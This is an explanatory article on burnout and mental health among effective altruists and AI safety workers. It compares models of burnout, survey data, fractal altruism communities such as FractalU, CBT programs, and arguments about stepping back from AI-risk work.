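Logan Strohl and Holly Elmore, who both write from their own experience as effective altruists, disagree about what happens in the mind of someone who burns out. In Strohl's model, someone realizes that a nuclear war or an AI disaster could kill everyone, and fear narrows their attention to survival and the wellbeing of others. They spend time among people who think about the same dangers, and come to believe that they should value things like impact and collaboration. Over a couple of years they rebuild their career, friendships and hobbies to match. Strohl thinks values are what move people to act, so a life arranged around values a person does not hold gives them very little motivation. They find it harder and harder to do anything, and eventually cannot think about work without panicking.

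Elmore, in her 2019 talk on scrupulosity, describes a loop in which an anxious person feels relief after obeying a rule and so learns to look for a rule the next time. As a small child she stopped eating meat, and her guilt about animals vanished. She came to believe, at some level, that the right rules could prevent all distress. Later she doubted herself compulsively. Scientists and rationalists treat self-doubt as a virtue, so they rewarded the anxious kind along with the healthy kind.

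She says EA's members respect self-care more than those of other moral communities she had known, and accept from the start that nobody can do everything. But they also made her feel responsible for things she would never have worried about alone, including the entire future. She believes EA selects for scrupulous people and that gathering them in one close community concentrates their scrupulosity.

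If Strohl is right, people should recover once they make room for what they actually care about. That may not be enough if Elmore is right, because they can start to feel guilty about something else. Elmore says that unless she first works on her sense of being worthless, she is only playing "whack-a-mole" with new symptoms.

On the whole, Alterman's history fits Strohl's model better. He describes himself as the happiest person he knew before EA, with little experience of mental illness, and he does not report that a new obsession replaced the old one. But bringing back films and poetry did not help him, so the model fits his case only if people must enjoy such things for their own sake to benefit from them. Elmore's loop better explains why he worked so hard, since he wrote that he needed to spend all his time becoming good because he did not want to be bad.

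Strohl later added that the model was incomplete. One commenter thought people burn out when they feel responsible for outcomes they have little power to change. Another asked whether burnout in EA differed from burnout among other office workers.

### What the surveys show

Personal stories cannot answer that last question. People who comment on an essay about burnout are mostly those who were moved by it, and people whom EA helped had less reason to write. A LessWrong commenter had spoken to about twenty effective altruists over five years, most of them senior or long-standing members. Many said that burnout had wrecked at least a year of their lives, and none said that burnout was not a problem. The commenter guessed that the problem was worse among effective altruists than in the general population, but twenty people who agree to talk about burnout are not a representative sample either.

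Rethink Priorities, a research organization, regularly surveys effective altruists and has asked whether their experiences with EA made their mental health better or worse.

| Survey and group | Better | About the same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all respondents | 36.9% | 39.4% | 14.3% |
| 2024, highly engaged | 39.9% | 33.5% | 18.3% |
| 2024, less engaged | 32.9% | 47.5% | 8.9% |
| 2022, all respondents | 36.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% |

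The rest did not know or were unsure. In 2024, highly engaged people were twice as likely as less engaged people to report harm, but they were also more likely to report a benefit, and the two groups' average scores were almost the same. These results are consistent with Alterman's suspicion that the most devoted members are at particular risk, but they do not support a claim that EA makes most of its members miserable.

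People who left because EA hurt them are unlikely to have answered the 2024 survey. When Alterman was at his worst, he had stopped replying even to his friends' messages. For harm to be as common as benefit among everyone who was ever involved, the survey would need to have missed about 23 more harmed people than helped people for every 100 who responded. That is a lot of people, but they could have left at any time since the movement began.

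In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, members of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team argued that the evidence "lightly points" towards EA being neutral or good for most people who engage with it. They suggested that choosing a cause can relieve guilt by giving people permission not to work on everything else. For example, someone who worried about climate change might worry less about their own emissions after joining. They acknowledged that the survey probably underrepresents people who left after bad experiences.

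A commenter whose role involves hearing about such experiences had expected worse results, and gave a reason to think that not too many harmed people were missing from them. If harmed people were leaving in large numbers, long-term members should report better effects than newer ones, but in 2022 newer members reported slightly larger benefits. However, Alterman kept going for a couple of years before his energy failed, so some of the newer members may not have been involved long enough to run into trouble.

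The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The community health team knew of nobody who had compared effective altruists with people of similar age, gender, country and education. When a reader of *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) asked for a baseline, Moss answered that it was unclear which group would make a good one, since movements differ so much in who joins them. Respondents also lack a baseline, because they have to guess how they would have felt if they had never come across EA.

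Smaller surveys do not settle whether the communities cause guilt and burnout. The 352 respondents in *2021 EA mental health survey results* reported depression and anxiety most often, but the organizers wanted to learn about members who struggle, not to measure how many do. In *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, which covers 303 people, more involved respondents had somewhat better mental health, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since people who feel well may find it easier to get involved.

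Evidence about why people leave is mostly secondhand. In the 2019 EA Survey, 27 percent of respondents knew someone who had drifted away. The reasons these respondents gave most often were a lack of interest (31 percent), bad experiences with other effective altruists (30 percent), too few opportunities to act on the ideas (28 percent) and a lack of friends who were interested (25 percent). Burnout is not among these four, but the respondents may not have known about it.

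In *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre (2026) invited effective altruists to take a new survey on mental health and productivity and promised results in April or May. They advertised it on the EA Forum, where people who have left the movement are least likely to see it.

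## What he and others propose instead

Alterman doubts that therapy and coaching are enough for the most devoted effective altruists. He had feared his own recovery because it meant going back to living as an instrument. A therapist can restore someone's strength, but if that person's philosophy requires them to devote all of it to others, they may soon exhaust it again. Alterman therefore wants such people to ask whether their philosophy really conflicts with living well.

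Alterman dropped therapists who treated his altruism as the illness. This startled a LessWrong reader, who argued that anything with such severe effects fits the dictionary definition of a pathology. The therapists may well have been right about the danger, but their approach drove him away.

### Arguing from the inside

Alterman told Clearer Thinking that he would try to reach his younger self by first arguing on the philosophy's own terms. He would say that burning out defeats its purpose, and that the programs he ran might fail while the movement looked for a replacement. He would then ask where the duty to help came from. He compared this to helping someone in a psychotic break who believes that elves are watching from a satellite. Flat denial doesn't work, so a friend first learns about the elves, then gradually shows the person that there is a world beyond them.

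Someone who accepts only the first step could repeat Alterman's mistake. That step recommends rest for the sake of the work, which is how he justified films and poems in the second stage of his burnout.

To avoid this, he suggests finding something to enjoy for its own sake in everything one does as a means to an end. He likes the systematic side of spreadsheets, for example, and thinks that even washing dishes can be absorbing. When his team was planning the first EA Global, they held dance parties between blocks of work. The parties gave them energy, but he thinks they were nourishing only because everyone took part wholeheartedly. He advises anyone who has collapsed and been lying on the floor for more than a month to tell someone who likes or loves them, and to ask for support.

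The evidence that these proposals work consists of Alterman's own recovery and the accounts of a few readers, one of whom credited the essay with ending eight months of self-loathing.

### Fractal altruism

Alterman's larger proposal is for communities to free people from having to choose between love, art, family and service to the world, which compete for the time of anyone who pursues them alone. People once had to choose between building a shelter and hunting while it was light, he writes, and they escaped that choice by living together. He calls the proposal "fractal altruism" because members would apply similar principles at the scale of the self, the neighbor and the world.

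He imagines a fairly ordinary neighborhood. A loose network of friends and relatives slowly moves to one part of a city, perhaps to share childcare or because a new university there employs most of them. It may have no central government, and most residents wouldn't have to care about the theory. The only difference from other close neighborhoods, such as New York's Chinatown, would be that many residents work on the world's problems with their neighbors' support. He does not want a commune, because he thinks communes rarely correct their mistakes or last long.

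The proposal depends on how many conflicts between people's goals a community can remove. Alterman imagines a tango class whose organizers could have put the same effort into a conference for entrepreneurs making meat alternatives. If both happen at once, the class gets new dance partners and the visitors get a fun way to know each other. Specialization also helps, because a team of grandparents who could run a daycare might be little use in AI policy, so their time with the children takes almost nothing away from the larger cause.

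He admits that some trade-offs would remain and that he is still working this part out. The grandparents are an easy case, but a skilled fundraiser who goes to the tango class isn't raising money that evening, and a community can't spend the same dollar on both a dance floor and a malaria net. The tango example is also awkward given his own history, because he once ruined dancing for himself by asking what use it was. Organizers who time a class to help a conference are asking the same question, though perhaps this does no harm if the dancers can forget the purpose.

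When people ask Alterman how anyone could balance so many values, he answers that they already manage to eat, cool down and entertain themselves every day without a spreadsheet. But hunger grows until a person eats, and people get no such signal about the needs of distant strangers, which is partly why effective altruists started calculating.

### Communities of belief and of chemistry

In the interview, Alterman contrasted two ways of bringing people together. One is a community of belief, such as EA, whose members share a conviction. These groups form fast, because one persuasive essay online can get strangers to start pooling resources. As an effective altruist, he could sleep on a couch in almost any developed country. But a host in Finland who shared only his beliefs would have found it strange to hear about trouble with his girlfriend. A fellow member might not help him move house,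 thinking they had more important things to do.

In a community of chemistry, people are drawn to each other and would struggle to say what they have in common. Alterman compares their ties to many ropes, and a shared belief to a single rope that has to take all the strain. His own group took about a year to form. At first everyone was connected through him, and he kept bringing friends together until they had friendships that did not involve him. He thinks ties based on chemistry are more likely to last when someone's life changes, whereas many of his connections from the Type Directors Club faded when he moved on from typography.

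The distinction fits his collapse, when all his new friends were colleagues and he was afraid to take up their time. But a year is a long wait for someone already too ill to get out of bed, and the two kinds of community overlap. Greenberg doubted that everyone in a large group could have chemistry with everyone else, and Alterman agreed. Alterman also accepted that people who join a local church for its beliefs may become real friends, and that the church then starts to work like a community of chemistry. A reader of his essay had replied that friendships in EA already grow beyond EA. If that is common, local groups could get much of the benefit by leaving more room for friendship.

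### What the New York projects have done

FractalU, or Fractal University, lists Alterman as one of its six founders on its website. Its teachers, most of whom have ordinary day jobs, hold classes on evenings and weekends, often in living rooms. Another founder, Priya Rose, writes as prigoose in *How to Start a School With Your Friends* that the idea came from a group of friends who met weekly to work through an online course on AI. The first semester had four classes, one of which Alterman helped create, and about 50 students. The second had 18 classes and more than 200 students, and by the end of the fifth, 62 people had taught there. The school is not a formal organization. Four volunteers advertise the courses and choose the teachers, who collect their own fees.

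Rose writes that only 5 to 15 percent of people finish a typical self-paced online course, and that the rate "skyrockets" when friends meet every week to take one together. She gives no completion rate for FractalU. The volunteers rarely accept teachers from outside the community because they find it hard to judge a stranger's skill and character from a form and a video call. That is sensible for a school that relies on trust, but it makes it harder for an isolated person to teach there.

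FractalU is part of a larger neighborhood project, which Fractal Collective dates to 2021, a year before Alterman's essay. Rose and her husband Andrew persuaded friends to rent apartments in their Brooklyn building. In *Fractal*, the introduction to a planned book, prigoose counts more than 60 residents there and eight other shared houses across the city. Alterman and Bridget MacAvoy's live-action role-play led to a more demanding sister school, the Fractal Institute for Arts & Technology. The idea has also spread to Boston, where Fractal Boston announced a third semester in *FBU Spring 2026 Courses*.

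The organizers want to reduce loneliness. Fractal NYC's *Fractal's emerging civic society* (2025) says a solid adult friendship takes about 100 hours of frequent meetings to form. But these accounts give numbers of buildings, classes and students, and do not report whether anyone became less lonely or recovered from burnout. Even if a survey found that residents were happy, the result would be hard to interpret, since people who move to live near friends already have friends. The neighborhood is also a poor test of fractal altruism. Alterman's plan needs a substantial group devoted to problems far beyond the city, while many of the neighborhood's members want to improve New York's civic and creative life, and some just want a well-rounded life of their own.

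Alterman expected shared support for parents to draw people into such a neighborhood and keep them there, but two of the founders, Rose and her husband, left the original building when she became pregnant. They did not want to raise a child there. Rose told Elle Griffin, in *“Friends” as the ideal community* (Elysian Press, 2024), that living there was like being at a festival all the time. The couple moved to another part of Brooklyn and helped friends settle within a ten-minute walk, and the friendships lasted, as Alterman would predict.

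### Therapy and peer support in EA

The movement's own help is easier to find and better documented. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a Community Health and Special Projects team, whose stated aim is to help the movement do as much good as it can and to address obstacles to that. Its remit is much wider than burnout. Members have also experimented with small peer support groups, but no published results show whether these prevent burnout.

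Rethink Wellbeing has collected more data. Its main program is an eight-week course in cognitive behavioral therapy, or CBT, which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. Participants learn from a workbook, practice between sessions and meet weekly for two hours in a guided group. The first program had 42 participants, and about 150 people took one of the organization's courses in 2024. In one year's results, CBT participants reported that their wellbeing rose 16 percent and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell roughly 20 to 30 percent. They also reported gaining the equivalent of about eight working hours a week. The organization says it has found similar results three years in a row.

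These results compare the same people before and after the course. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so some would have improved anyway. The extra hours are participants' own estimates. Rethink Wellbeing has also registered a trial to test whether a cheaper version of the course works as well as the original, but comparing versions will not show how participants would have fared without the course.

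Alterman worried that treatment would send people back to the same demands. In 2024, about one in five participants reported feeling more committed to EA's ideas after the program, and none reported feeling less committed. If the reported benefits are real, many people can feel better without giving up the philosophy. But people can be committed to EA without believing they have a duty to maximize, and eight weeks is too short to show whether they burn out again. The program's manager has acknowledged that basing one's self-worth on productivity can harm mental health and rarely makes people more productive.

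### Support for people who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety may need therapists who understand why they are afraid. A psychotherapist who treats them gives the disguised example of a woman who became more anxious after her therapist dismissed her fear of AI as irrational. Advocates of dedicated services have suggested a vetted network of therapists, peer groups, training for managers and an AI safety version of Rethink Wellbeing's courses. Rethink Wellbeing planned to make the field a priority for a course in November 2026.

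Greenberg has discussed a survey of 80 people who work on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider important. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 59 percent reported burnout and 56 percent guilt. A forum commenter compared some of the results with studies of PhD students and postdocs.

| Problem | People in the survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
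| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Had considered leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51%, because of work-related mental health concerns |

The studies asked different questions, so the table cannot show which group is worse off. The commenter used it to question whether working in AI safety is unusually harmful. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers would explain much of the suffering in the field, though people there may like to think they suffer because their work matters so much.

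Someone replied that academia has low pay and too many PhDs for its jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money, so similar distress in both fields would suggest that thinking about catastrophe does extra damage. They added that academia has known about its crisis for decades without solving it, so it has few remedies to offer.

But AI safety careers are often insecure too. The commenter cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers at self-described AI safety organizations in 2025, which is probably too low, and a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, and then people have to apply for something else. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, followed 18 participants for five months after their extended fellowships, and about three of them were unemployed. If insecurity causes much of the distress, longer contracts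 might help more than therapists who understand AI risk.

Making more therapists available may also not lead more people to see one. A directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers of therapy and coaching, but one coach had received only about a dozen inquiries from the community in nearly five years, not counting those at conferences. Alterman's case suggests one reason is that people who think their time belongs to others may not feel entitled to ask for help.

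### Permission to step back

Some people in AI-risk circles think the pressure should ease. The 2025 post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would be solved by default. Others told him to keep working because of the 1 percent chance that he was wrong. According to the post, 1 percent of something huge is still huge, but a person whose top priority has just become perhaps 100 times less important should notice that, and others should let them step back. A commenter objected that most informed people do not expect alignment to be solved by default, but agreed that other problems and people's emotional health matter too.

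The post offers less freedom than its title suggests. Most of its alternatives are other problems with AI, such as keeping powerful systems secure and avoiding cruelty to any that are sentient. Its permission to step back, unlike Alterman's, also depends largely on a probability, so a more pessimistic forecast could take it away.

Valentine, a longtime member of the rationalist community, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that the community pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025. Valentine suspected that some people's fear of AI expresses older pain, which makes the danger always seem to be growing. Fear may help people escape an immediate danger, but it exhausts them when the danger unfolds over decades. Valentine did not deny that the danger was real, but wanted people to aim for a future they would like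 to live in.

Critics thought the date made little sense. One said most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected the decisive period between about 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would hardly prove them wrong. Another called sprinting now and resting in 2028 "exactly the wrong policy" because people should rest now and work harder as the end gets near. A third thought work was most valuable now, while governments and others were still making up their minds. Valentine conceded that choosing a date was much harder than the post had assumed.

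The test may never be run as Valentine intended. One *AI 2027* author said in the discussion that his forecast had shifted later by about a year. That scenario helped inspire the deadline. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again, so 2028 is unlikely to feel like 2025 to people who follow its forecasts, and those who put off rest until a calm moment could wait a long time.

The same discussion turned into an argument about working hours. One participant worked 50 to 70 hours a week, took two to four weeks of vacation a year and felt fine. Another said that people become less effective after about 40 hours a week, and that working more than that backfires after about 12 weeks. A third did not believe this, having worked long hours for much longer than 12 weeks. A fourth thought the research should only weakly guide people who know their own limits, but would still bet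 that a culture of working more than 60 hours a week makes an organization less productive unless it takes special care to hire people suited to those hours.
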